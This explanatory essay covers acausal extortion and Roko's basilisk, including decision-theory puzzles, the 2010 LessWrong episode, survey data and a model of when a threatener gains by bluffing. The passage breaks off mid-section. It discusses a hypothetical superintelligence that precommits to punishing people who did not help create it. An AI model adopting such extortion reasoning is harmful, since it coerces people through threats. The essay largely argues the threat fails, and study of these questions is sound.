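# Acausal extortion: how the threat is supposed to work, why many researchers dismiss it, and what remains disputed

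## What acausal extortion is and how the worry began

Acausal extortion, often called "acausal blackmail", is a hypothetical kind of threat between agents who cannot communicate. The threatener sends no message and cannot physically affect the target before she decides. She would give in only because she predicts what the threatener would otherwise do to her, and the threatener has a reason to threaten her only if it can predict that she will give in. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It became famous through Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks) punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

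Users of LessWrong, the discussion forum where the thought experiment appeared, mostly rejected it. The forum's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued that nobody alive knows enough to become the target of such a threat, even if they tried. The idea has still frightened some people, partly because of how Yudkowsky first reacted to it.

### Extortion and trade

An ordinary protection racket has most of the parts of acausal extortion. Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper to pay $100 or have her window broken. If she pays, she loses $100 and the gang gains it. If she refuses and the gang breaks the window, she loses $500 and the gang loses perhaps $20 in trouble and risk. If she refuses and the gang does nothing, both are as well off as if the gang had never come.

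The Alignment Forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* lists conditions that this example meets. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener, but worse for the victim than the default, in which there is no threat. Carrying out the threat must also be worse for the threatener than either dropping the matter or never having raised it. The gang profits only from the shopkeeper's belief that it would break a window, and much of the argument about acausal extortion depends on that fact.

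Extortion, then, is a threat that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener did not exist. By contrast, if a glazier offers to sell the shopkeeper a stronger window for $100, she can decline and be exactly where she was, and she accepts only if she prefers the window to the money. A reputation for paying off gangs also attracts more gangs, whereas being known for buying things attracts sellers.

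The main point of the Alignment Forum post is that the border between extortion and bargaining is not sharp. A supplier who swears to walk away unless the shopkeeper pays more is like an extortionist in that he wants her to believe him and loses money if he has to follow through. He is still only bargaining if his leaving puts her back where she would have been without him. But if she has built her whole business around his deliveries, his leaving may hurt her more than never having met him, and whether he is extorting her then depends on which default one picks. Roko's basilisk is clearly extortion, because a person whom an AI singles out for punishment is worse off than if that AI had never existed.

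### Prediction in place of contact

Acausal trade is defined on the EA Forum as a speculative form of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or causally affect each other, yet both gain by predicting what the other wants and doing it. For a rough example, suppose a woman dies long before her great-grandson is born. She can affect him, through a will for instance, but he cannot affect her. She leaves him money because she expects that an heir with money would keep up her garden, and he keeps it up because he knows she was counting on it. Each has done something for the other based on a guess.

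She might instead leave the money because she expects that an heir who didn't get it would publish her embarrassing letters. Her great-grandson has sent nothing back through time, and she is acting only on her own idea of him. Whether he has threatened her depends on how accurate that idea is. If she is only imagining a spiteful descendant, the real one doesn't affect her decision, since she would have made the same will whatever he was going to be like. But if she somehow knew his mind exactly, his actual character would partly determine what she does.

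### Two puzzles about prediction

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take such links into account when it chooses. Two puzzles are enough to show the disagreement.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first in 1960. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. It contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that the player would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. Should the player take only the opaque box or both?

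Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Taking both boxes cannot change what is already inside them. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So a follower of CDT takes both, whatever *p* is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000, and a player who takes both can expect $11,000. With these prizes, taking only the opaque box is still the better news whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

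In logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. To forecast the player's choice, the predictor must in some sense have already worked out what the player's decision procedure leads to. The player's deliberation repeats that calculation and reaches the same result. A follower of these theories therefore takes one box, as a follower of EDT does, but for a different reason. EDT treats the choice as evidence about the box, while logical decision theories hold that the choice and the prediction come from the same procedure, and that the agent settles its output by choosing.

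The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs that the LessWrong wiki uses in its article on Roko's basilisk. Each of two players either cooperates or defects:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. It pays $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

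If the other player is an exact copy of you, facing the same choice in another room, you will both make the same move, so you will either both get $10 or both get $1. A follower of CDT still defects, because her move does not cause her copy's move and defecting earns her more whichever move the copy makes. EDT favours cooperating, because choosing to cooperate is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A follower of a logical decision theory also cooperates, because she reasons that the same decision procedure is running in both rooms and that her choice settles what it does in both.

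CDT is the most popular view among people who work on decision theory, according to LessWrong. Yudkowsky proposed the first of the logical theories, timeless decision theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai followed it with updateless decision theory. Functional decision theory is a later member of the family. Under timeless decision theory, two agents who are not copies can also cooperate if both follow the theory and each knows that the other does. This work was unfinished in 2010. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to what its editors regard as pseudoscience, Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory leaves the formal statement of the theory for later. LessWrong's wiki acknowledges that updateless decision theory also lacks a full formal statement.

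These theories appear to let agents cooperate without contact. An agent that can keep a promise after it stops benefiting from doing so is a good partner, even for somebody who will never meet it. But such an agent might equally carry out a threat that no longer benefits it. After Yudkowsky had described his theory at a workshop, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who posted on LessWrong, raised this possibility in March 2010 and called it acausal blackmail. By the summer, people at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were discussing something like Roko's scenario. This history comes from RationalWiki's article, which also notes that Roko was an intern at the institute at the time.

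### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 Roko, a prolific contributor to LessWrong, published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It followed a post from the day before about people who want to give everything they can to preventing human extinction and feel guilty towards their families for it. Most of the new post is hard to follow for anyone outside the forum. It became famous for one paragraph about an AI that humans might build on purpose and get right.

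The AI Roko imagined would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would collectively want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had grown further morally. An AI with that goal would not be bound by the moral errors of the time when it was built. In 2010, forum members were still seriously considering it as a goal for a safe superintelligence.

Roko worried that such an AI's goodness might lead it to punish people. Every day without it, people die whom it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have worked harder to create it sooner. If it reasoned according to the logical decision theories, he wrote, it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all their disposable income. (A precommitment binds an agent in advance to a later act, even one that will then work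 against its goals; existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.) Expecting punishment would make people give more. He granted that this would be unjust, and called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Under this argument, people who had never considered the matter were in no danger, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not foresee it. Those who had thought it through were the most exposed, because they had the best chance of modelling the AI's reasoning and so foreseeing the threat. The post alarmed some readers because, by its own logic, reading it raised their risk. A commenter noted its similarity to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that harms whoever looks at it, which Langford called a basilisk. Another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011.

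Roko used Yudkowsky's decision theory to object to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's goal for a future AI. In the comments, he wrote that he wanted to replace it with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Popular retellings often reverse his conclusion and present him as urging people to appease the machine. He also suggested that donors who were already worried could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give away any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, they would win in some branch of reality, so they could count the bargain as kept.

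Roko does not seem to have thought the danger likely. Some months later, he put the relevant probability at about 1 in 500, in a comment where he also wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

### The reply, the deletion and the ban

Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute was already having nightmares about the scenario. Yudkowsky quoted that remark and replied furiously, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that people should take up beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, and he doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough about a distant superintelligence to give it a motive for blackmail. But he also wrote that thinking about such agents in sufficient detail was the only thing that could give them that motive, and that Roko had "potentially" added to it.

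Within four hours Yudkowsky had removed the post and the discussion under it. He wrote in his notice that the original version had done psychological damage to some readers, which would be reason enough to shut the thread down "even if all issues discussed failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". He then banned the subject. Roko deleted his other posts and comments and left the site. The ban lasted a little over five years, until October 2015, and moderators enforced it by deleting later discussions. According to RationalWiki's editors, those discussions consisted largely of arguments against the basilisk, so frightened readers had a harder time finding reasons not to be afraid.

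Yudkowsky explained his reaction years later in Reddit comments that LessWrong reproduces at length. He said that yelling at Roko had been very foolish. He had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people hurt for knowing it had promptly posted it on the public internet. It seemed obvious to him that an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would not behave as Roko described. But he had immediately generalised from Roko's scenario to all its possible variants, and he feared that "some unknown variant of it might" present a real hazard. He regarded the whole class as information hazards, meaning information that can harm people by being known or spread. Because he saw no benefit to readers from any of the variants, he did not think he needed to work out how probable the harm was.

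Yudkowsky gave this account of his own motives after the affair had embarrassed him, so it deserves some caution. Most of it fits what he wrote in 2010. In the deletion notice, he already gave readers' distress as a sufficient reason and hoped that the ideas were false. But "hopefully" is a weaker word than "obviously", and in his original reply he treated a superintelligence with a motive to extort people as a real possibility. Most likely, he dismissed the particular AI in Roko's story but took seriously the chance that some other agent could do what Roko described. He later claimed something close to this, though a stranger reading his reply, with its capital letters, could hardly have worked it out.

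### What outsiders concluded

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The passage described an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". It later became a separate article, partly because distressed LessWrong readers had begun writing to RationalWiki's editors for help with a subject they could not discuss on LessWrong. With no discussion on the forum, that article was the main public source on the affair for several years.

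The story reached a wider public in 2014, when the webcomic xkcd alluded to it and the magazine Slate ran David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that anyone committed to timeless decision theory makes the threat more real by thinking about it, and that at least some LessWrong members accepted every premise it needed, though he did not claim that the basilisk was likely to exist. LessWrong replies that outside accounts making this kind of claim have produced no evidence for it apart from the moderation itself. That complaint is fair, but the ban is also why better evidence was so hard to collect.

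RationalWiki later took a more careful position. By 2021 its article said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believed the basilisk to be true, but that they did accept almost all of its premises. There is some truth in this, since many on the forum expected superintelligence, took the logical decision theories seriously, and thought that an accurate simulation of a person would in the relevant sense *be* that person. But the argument also needs the premise that the AI would gain by carrying out the punishment, which the forum's commenters denied from the start.

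The surviving testimony about how many people believed the argument in 2010 is thin and appears to conflict. LessWrong's article records broad rejection at the time. RationalWiki's editors describe commenters who complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk, but also say that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion, the anthropologist Beth Singler describes uproar and anxiety on the forum. These reports are compatible, since people can be upset by an argument they reject. Gwern Branwen, a long-standing user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously, and remarked that outsiders who were sure how it affected people never seemed to know anyone affected.

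The only real data on how many people accept Roko's argument come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which reports on a questionnaire for readers of the forum and of the blogs that grew up around it. Of the 1,469 people who said whether they thought the argument correct, 1,055 (72%) answered no. Another 339 (23%) thought it correct but held that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (5%) answered yes without qualification. The 5% may be too high, because eight of those 75 had also said that they did not know what the basilisk was, and any survey includes a few people who say yes regardless of the question.

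Anxiety was more common than belief. About 9% of respondents had felt some anxiety over the basilisk, and another 12% had too but attributed it to worrying about everything. Most of the worry was brief. Of the 804 people who reported having worried for any length of time, 711 said their longest spell lasted an hour or less, and 13 said it lasted a month or more. The respondents were self-selected and answered six years after the event, so the figures cannot establish what the forum thought in July 2010. They are evidence against the claim that the idea gripped the whole community, but they also show that journalists did not invent the lasting distress, which was real though rare.

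In the same survey, about 13% of respondents believed that thought experiments *like* the basilisk were dangerous for decision-theoretic reasons, more than twice the share who gave Roko's own argument an unqualified yes. So a good many respondents seem to have shared something like Yudkowsky's worry that another version of the argument might work even though the published one fails. One respondent complained in a write-in answer that Roko's basilisk was so ridiculous that it had kept most people, inside LessWrong and out, from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade.

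The complaint points to a confusion that has existed since the first day, because two separate questions go under one name. One is whether a superintelligence that does not yet exist can extort a human in this way. The other is whether highly capable agents, able to inspect or simulate one another, could extort each other. The human case depends heavily on how much a person could know about a mind that nobody has built. Advanced agents might not face that limit, since the detailed mutual knowledge that would let them cooperate without contact might also let one of them threaten another. Yudkowsky has long answered no to the question about humans. He argues that rational advanced agents would ignore such threats, but, as LessWrong acknowledges, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

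## How the threat is meant to work and whether it would be carried out

LessWrong's article on Roko's basilisk explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob, who comes into existence after her. Both follow a logical decision theory, and each knows the other's source code. Bob is programmed to reward Alice if she left him a large sum of money and to punish her if she didn't. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she knows from his source code what he will do. She therefore leaves him the money, so Bob has extorted it from her without ever communicating with her.

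The article doesn't specify the likes and dislikes, so suppose Alice owns an orchard and wants it to outlive her. If she leaves Bob $10,000, he will let the orchard stand. If she leaves him nothing, he will pay a logging firm $1,000 to cut it down, although he has no use for the timber. This is extortion rather than trade because, without Bob, the trees would be safe and Alice could leave her money to whomever she liked.

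For the threat to work, all of the following have to be true:

1. Alice expects Bob to exist.
2. Alice correctly predicts Bob's policy, the rule that says in advance what he will do in each situation he may meet. His rule is to spare the orchard if there is money and fell it if there is none.
3. Alice would rather lose $10,000 than the orchard.
4. Bob has this policy because of how Alice responds to it. He knows her program too, and can work out that threatening her pays.
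5. Bob finds out what Alice did.
6. If Alice left nothing, Bob really does pay the loggers.

Bob can easily find out what Alice did by looking in the account, because her choice affects him in the usual physical way. Bob's influence on Alice is unusual because it exists only to the extent that her prediction depends on what he is really like.

Bob's reason for having the policy also matters. Suppose a quirk in his programming made him fell the orchards of people who left him no money, regardless of how they would respond to the policy. Alice might still pay him, much as she might pay for flood defences, but her willingness to pay would not be why she faced the danger. In acausal extortion, the threatener targets people because they would give in, and gains nothing from threatening anyone who would not.

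If the threat succeeds, Alice pays, the trees stay up, and nobody finds out whether Bob would have hired the loggers. Her payment still depends on what he would have done if she had refused, and most of the dispute about whether an AI could extort anyone in this way is about whether it would carry out the threat.

### What a message and a reputation do in ordinary extortion

A protection gang needs much less than Bob does to make its threat work. It sends someone to tell the shopkeeper the price and what will happen if she doesn't pay. The gang's reputation gives her grounds to believe the threat, since she has seen the broken windows of people who refused.

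It is hard to make a threat believable because carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called this a threat's "built-in implausibility" and listed four ways of overcoming it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit he loses if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or he can appear irrational, if necessary by being irrational.

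The idea of binding oneself owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied adversaries who watch and interpret each other's behaviour, and who consider the expectations their own actions create. Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that his central idea came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. The idea was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows that the army will have to fight.

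Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, provided the other side believes it. A country that wants to deter its enemies must therefore have the right intentions, or deliberately acquire them, and communicate them persuasively.

Bob can't use any of these methods, because they all require the threatener to do something the target can observe before she decides, and Bob does not exist before Alice decides. His program may contain an unbreakable commitment to fell orchards, but that helps him only if Alice can already read the program. Her knowledge of his code has to replace both the message and the reputation, so the example assumes she knows all of it.

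A gang also has a motive for breaking the window after the shopkeeper has refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates the one-shot threat, which involves only two parties, from the more common case in which other people are watching. Breaking the window may persuade the next shopkeeper to pay, even though it will not get any money out of this one. That is an ordinary causal benefit, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would count it.

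Bob could have the same motive if other people were around to see him fell Alice's orchard, since he might do it to frighten them. But he would then be extorting his contemporaries, whom he can reach with a message, and Alice's refusal would be little more than a pretext. The AI in Roko's story could not get what it wants even this way. It wants people to have worked harder to create it sooner, and once it exists, frightening people cannot change how hard they worked.

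### The past is already fixed

Suppose Alice has died and left Bob nothing. Paying the loggers now would leave him $1,000 poorer and still without an inheritance, so a Bob who follows CDT will leave the trees alone. Alice can see this in his program, so she never has a reason to pay him. According to LessWrong, a Bob who ran CDT therefore couldn't blackmail her.

The oldest objection to Roko's basilisk is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment after a refusal, because the future cannot cause the past. Commenters on the forum raised it in 2010, writing that an AI that already existed would by default see punishing people for their past decisions as a waste of resources. In a Reddit comment that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to 4 August 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle.

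A commenter in the forum discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argues that a rational agent would ask how much to divert from its own goals to such a scheme, not whether to do everything it can to bring the scheme about. The commenter thinks it very plausible that every rational agent would answer "none".

Roko's post answered this objection by suggesting that the AI might have precommitted to punishing people. But a precommitment can affect the other side's choice only if it comes first, as with the burned bridge. Even an AI that binds itself on its first day does so after everyone has decided whether to help build it, so the objection to the punishment also applies to the binding. The AI's designers could have bound it earlier, but they would have to want a machine that uses its resources to hurt people like themselves.

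An AI could also conceivably reason as if it had bound itself beforehand, even though it never had the opportunity. Logical decision theories address whether an agent should reason this way. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes formalising precommitment as an important part of an open question in philosophy and computer science, so there is no completed theory that settles the matter.

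Another way to answer the objection is to give the AI a causal reason to carry out the threat. A poster in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that the AI might suspect it is in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will punish it if it doesn't adopt the basilisk's policy.

A commenter there allows that this might work but notes that the simulator would need a reason to enforce the rule. Perhaps it fears a simulator of its own, and the chain of fear could be very long. If the chain ends, somebody at the top has nobody to fear and no reason to punish anyone, and those below who can work this out have no reason either. Some of the fear could survive if they don't know how far up the chain they are. But the argument then rests on a guess about what an unknown simulator wants, for which there is no evidence, and no longer on Alice predicting Bob.

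### Why logical decision theories reopen the question

If everyone accepted CDT, the matter would be mostly settled. But the reasoning that defeats Bob also stops a player who wants to cooperate with her own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. If the copy made her move yesterday, cooperating today cannot change it, so a follower of CDT defects. Her copy reasoned the same way, so both end up with less than if both had cooperated.

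Anyone who thinks the two copies have made a mistake has given up the principle that it is pointless to act for the sake of something already settled, and so needs a different reason to think Bob would spare the orchard. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2014, writing that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly also challenges to the first obvious reason why the basilisk would never work.

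A well-known case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is closer to Bob's situation, because the payment comes after the benefit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. The driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. Once in town, the man would gain nothing by paying. If he follows CDT, he wouldn't pay, so the driver can tell this and leaves him in the desert. Followers of logical decision theories would pay, so they get the lift, and they count this in favour of their view.

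Bob is in a similar position, but with a threat instead of a promise. Carrying out the threat would use up some of his resources, and its only benefit to him would come from someone having predicted it.

So a Bob who follows a logical decision theory asks what his program should output wherever it runs, rather than what felling the trees would cause now. In so far as Alice models him accurately, she has in effect a copy of that program in her head. If its output is to fell the orchard of anyone who leaves nothing, Alice foresees this and pays, so Bob gains $10,000 and never hires the loggers. If its output is to spare the orchard regardless, Alice foresees that too, and he gets nothing. LessWrong compares this correlation between Alice's decision and Bob's to the one between two copies of a program playing a prisoner's dilemma.

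The two cases are alike in their correlation, but the parties' interests differ. Two copies who cooperate are both better off than if they had both defected. Alice would be better off if threats had no effect on her, since a Bob who understood that would expect a threat to cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. According to LessWrong, the decision procedures that allow cooperation with a copy can also follow through on acausal threats and promises, but this does not imply that they can be blackmailed. Whether Alice could adopt a policy of refusing is a separate question from whether Bob has a reason to threaten her.

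### Would an AI care about its own past?

Bob's calculation requires him to follow a logical decision theory, and it isn't obvious that an advanced AI would. One argument that it would is that nearly any agent, whatever its goals, does better if others can rely on its deals. A measure is "instrumentally convergent" when it is useful for so many goals that very different agents could be expected to adopt it. In an exchange on the forum, the user tailcalled agreed that becoming an agent who makes acausal deals might be instrumentally convergent, but only for deals that start in the agent's future.

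The reasoning is easiest to see with Newcomb's two boxes. Suppose an AI follows CDT and can rewrite its own program on Monday. If the predictor will examine it on Tuesday and fill the boxes accordingly, becoming an agent that takes only the opaque box causes that box to contain $1 million, so CDT recommends the change. But if the predictor examined the AI on Sunday, nothing the AI does on Monday can affect what is in the box, so it has no reason to turn down the extra $1,000. The AI will therefore rewrite itself into an agent that honours acausal deals beginning after Monday and ignores all earlier ones.

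People can only decide whether to help create a superintelligence before it exists. If tailcalled is right, an AI that started out with causal decision theory would never come to care about threatening the people who made those decisions.

The other poster, who feared that the basilisk might work, argued that an AI might already have learnt timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back to a version that disregarded the past. In reply, tailcalled said that learning about a theory does not imply adopting it. The poster also suggested that a superintelligence might want to exist in a larger share of possible worlds, and might realise that acausal blackmail was a way to achieve this. But tailcalled pointed out that CDT doesn't consider possible worlds in that way, so a follower of CDT would not come to this conclusion just by thinking harder.

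The poster's remaining argument was that nothing would weed out fully timeless agents, because they would be at no disadvantage against agents who cared only about future deals. That seems doubtful. The two kinds of agent do equally well on deals that begin after they exist, but the fully timeless agent sometimes has to spend money on earlier ones, for instance by hiring loggers when Alice has left nothing. The other agent keeps its money, so any competition once both exist will slightly favour it.

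So tailcalled seems to be right about where a follower of CDT would end up. This doesn't prove that no AI would care about its past, and tailcalled didn't claim to have proved that. In the same comments, tailcalled accepts that effective agents could conceivably reason in the poster's way, and denies only that such an agent would arise by default, "without someone putting it in there". Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, or whether it would strictly follow one at all. The objection that the past is already fixed is strong against an AI that begins with CDT, but much weaker against one that begins with something else.

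### The advantage of bluffing

Yudkowsky's second point in 2014 applies even to an AI that follows a logical decision theory. Even if Bob cares about how Alice predicts him, he would still most like her to believe the threat without his having to hire anybody. Yudkowsky wrote that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to be believed "without actually expending resources on following through with the blackmail". He compared it to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who convinces the other that he will cooperate if and only if she does, then defects after she cooperates.

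*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a later forum post for readers frightened by the subject, reprints Yudkowsky's comment and calls it still a fairly good explanation. Yudkowsky wrote the comment with some reluctance, because describing an obstacle might help somebody find a way around it, and he said he was leaving other obstacles out. Readers can't assess the arguments he hasn't published, but they can check the one about bluffing with a little algebra.

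Let *g* be the threatener's gain if the target complies, and *c* the cost of punishing her if she refuses. Let *p* be the chance that she complies if the policy is real, so that the threatener would in fact punish a refusal. Let *b* be the chance that she complies if the policy is a bluff. On average, the two policies are worth

real policy: *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

bluff: *bg*

so follow-through pays only if

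(*p* − *b*)*g* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The left side is the extra compliance the threatener gets by meaning its threat, multiplied by what compliance is worth. The right side is the threatener's expected loss from punishing, which counts only when the target refuses, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. As *credible commitments*, a text on threats and promises between states, observes, those who make threats lose something if the threats fail, while those who make promises lose something if the promises succeed.

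In the orchard case, counted in thousands of dollars, *g* is 10 and *c* is 1. Alice always complied with a real threat, but suppose now that Bob faces somebody less predictable, who complies with a real threat one time in five, so that *p* is 0.2. The real policy is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. What Bob should do depends on how she responds to a bluff:

| Compliance if real (*p*) | Compliance if bluff (*b*) | Value of real policy | Value of bluff |
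|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bob does better with a real threat if Alice never complies with a bluff, but he does better by bluffing if she is as likely to comply with a bluff as with a real threat. In the second case, bluffing leaves him 0.8 better off, which is the amount he would otherwise expect to spend on loggers. He breaks even when her chance of complying with a bluff is 0.12, so a real threat is the better choice only if it raises her chance of complying by more than eight percentage points. The bottom row shows the original Alice, who reads Bob's program without error and always gives in to a threat she knows is real.

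The word "bluff" is slightly misleading here, because a threatener who sends no message has nothing to fake. A gang that bluffs has to send its message, and it may ruin its reputation if people find out that it never breaks any windows. Bob bluffs just by leaving orchards alone, and a superintelligence bluffs just by never punishing anybody for failing to help it. So *b* is the chance that people will comply with a threat they have imagined, when the AI they are thinking of would do nothing to them.

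Newcomb's problem has the same structure, so this argument should also appeal to followers of logical decision theories. Let *p* now be the chance that the opaque box is full if the player takes only that box, and *b* the chance that it is full if she takes both. Taking one box is better only if *p* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001, the smaller prize divided by the larger.

If the predictor fills the box regardless of what it expects the player to do, then *p* equals *b*, and a follower of a logical decision theory takes both boxes like anyone else. These theories recommend giving up the extra $1,000 only when the contents of the box depend on whether the player would give it up. Likewise, they recommend that Bob hire the loggers only when Alice's payment depends on whether he would hire them.

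This model is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a superintelligence. It has a single target, treats her probability of complying as given, and assumes the threatener can count the gain from her compliance even though her decision is in the past. This last assumption favours the threat because it ignores the objection from CDT.

It also leaves out the possibility that a threat makes people hostile. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reports that Gerard, a commenter on Roko's post, expected such threats to produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the gates of the Singularity Institute rather than more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. If enough people react as Gerard expected, the threat could delay the AI it was supposed to hasten, even if everyone believes it.

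### Cheap punishment and small effects

A thousand dollars is a tenth of what Bob hopes to get from Alice. A superintelligence might have such vast resources that punishing somebody would cost it next to nothing, and people who think that the basilisk could work often make this reply. Dividing the inequality by *g* shows how much it achieves:

*p* − *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*/*g*

With *c* at 1, the real policy had to raise compliance by more than eight percentage points. If *c* falls to 0.001 and nothing else changes, the required difference shrinks to 0.008 of a percentage point. That makes the threat much more plausible, but a low *c* doesn't make *p* higher than *b*. If both are 0.2, the real policy is worth 1.9992 and the bluff is worth 2, so bluffing is still better.

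One of the basilisk's defenders on the forum has proposed a way to further reduce the resources the AI would expect to use. It could carry out the threat only in some possible universes, picked out by random features that make them relatively rare. But a threat so rarely carried out is presumably also less persuasive, and bluffing would still require no resources in any universe.

Even if *c* were exactly zero, the two policies would be equally good when *p* and *b* are equal, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone. The cost could be negative only for an agent that valued punishing people for its own sake. Such an agent would not be an extortionist in the sense used here, and Roko's argument gives no reason to expect one.

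The other common reply is that existing sooner could be worth so much to an AI that follow-through would be worthwhile even if it made people only slightly more likely to help. This is false with the orchard's numbers. If a real policy raises compliance from 0.20 to 0.21, Bob gains an extra 0.1 and spends 0.79 on loggers. But if the gain is 1,000 instead of 10, he gains an extra 10 for the same 0.79. So the reply is correct if the gain is large enough. Like the reply that punishment would take few resources, it relies on making the ratio *c*/*g* smaller.

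The comparison relevant to the AI is between meaning the threat and not meaning it. Defenders of the argument tend instead to compare a world where people have heard of the threat with one where they haven't. They correctly observe that fear would move at least a few people to help, but those few could all belong to *b*.

Suppose that 10,000 people hear of the idea and 20 of them are frightened into helping. If those 20 would have been just as frightened had the future AI been harmless, the AI gets their help whether or not it would carry out the threat. Following through against the other 9,980 would use some resources, however few, and bring in no more helpers. The number 20 is invented and may be too high. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* believes that nobody has changed what they invest in creating AI because of the basilisk. If so, *p* and *b* are both about zero,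 and a policy of really following through would use resources without gaining any help.

The same commenter mentions having met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. *credible commitments* suggests that a reward might be the more natural method. It argues that, in practice, threats work best for deterring people from acting and promises work best for getting them to act, and Roko's AI wants people to act. But hopes of a reward depend on *p* and *b* in much the same way. If giving the reward reduces the AI's gain by *r*, keeping the promise is worth *p*(*g* − *r*) and breaking it is worth *bg*, so keeping it is better for the AI only if (*p* − *b*)*g* > *pr*. An AI that people have already built would do best by withholding the reward they had trusted it to give.

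So *p* must be greater than *b*, however little the threatener would lose by punishing and however much it would gain from compliance. The target must be more likely to comply with a threatener that would really punish her than with one that would not, and fear alone can't make that difference if she would feel it equally in both cases. If she can't tell the two kinds of threatener apart, and knows it, she can work out that the threatener would gain nothing by punishing her, which gives her a reason to refuse. Alice can tell them apart because she has Bob's complete source code, but nobody has the source code of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

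## Whether a human can know enough to be threatened

In Newcomb's problem, a nearly infallible predictor fills the boxes based on what it expects an ordinary person to choose. If a future superintelligence tried to extort a human, the roles would be reversed, because the superintelligence would choose whether to punish and the human would have to predict its choice.

People who call the danger to humans negligible most often argue that no human can make such a prediction. In his 2014 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that under timeless decision theory, two agents must know certain things about each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even when both are trying to. He added that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me" who knows enough to get themselves blackmailed, even if they were deliberately trying. Two AIs that knew a great deal about each other might cooperate with confidence.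 But a human target would have to work hard to understand an agent just to give it a reason to hurt her, and Yudkowsky asked why anybody would.

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, bases a version of this argument on computing power. He argues that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI requires simulating it in great detail, which would take a huge brain. "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count," he writes. He doesn't know how big the brain would need to be, but he would want one at least the size of a planet.

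Neither of them defines how much knowledge would be enough. The nearest thing to a definition comes from research on computer programs that can read each other's code.

### Programs that read each other

In the 1940s, John von Neumann described computer programs as having two roles. A program is a list of instructions, and it is also a file that other programs can read. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to game theory. Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma by each handing in a program that will make the move for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. Both players could hand in this one:

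*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

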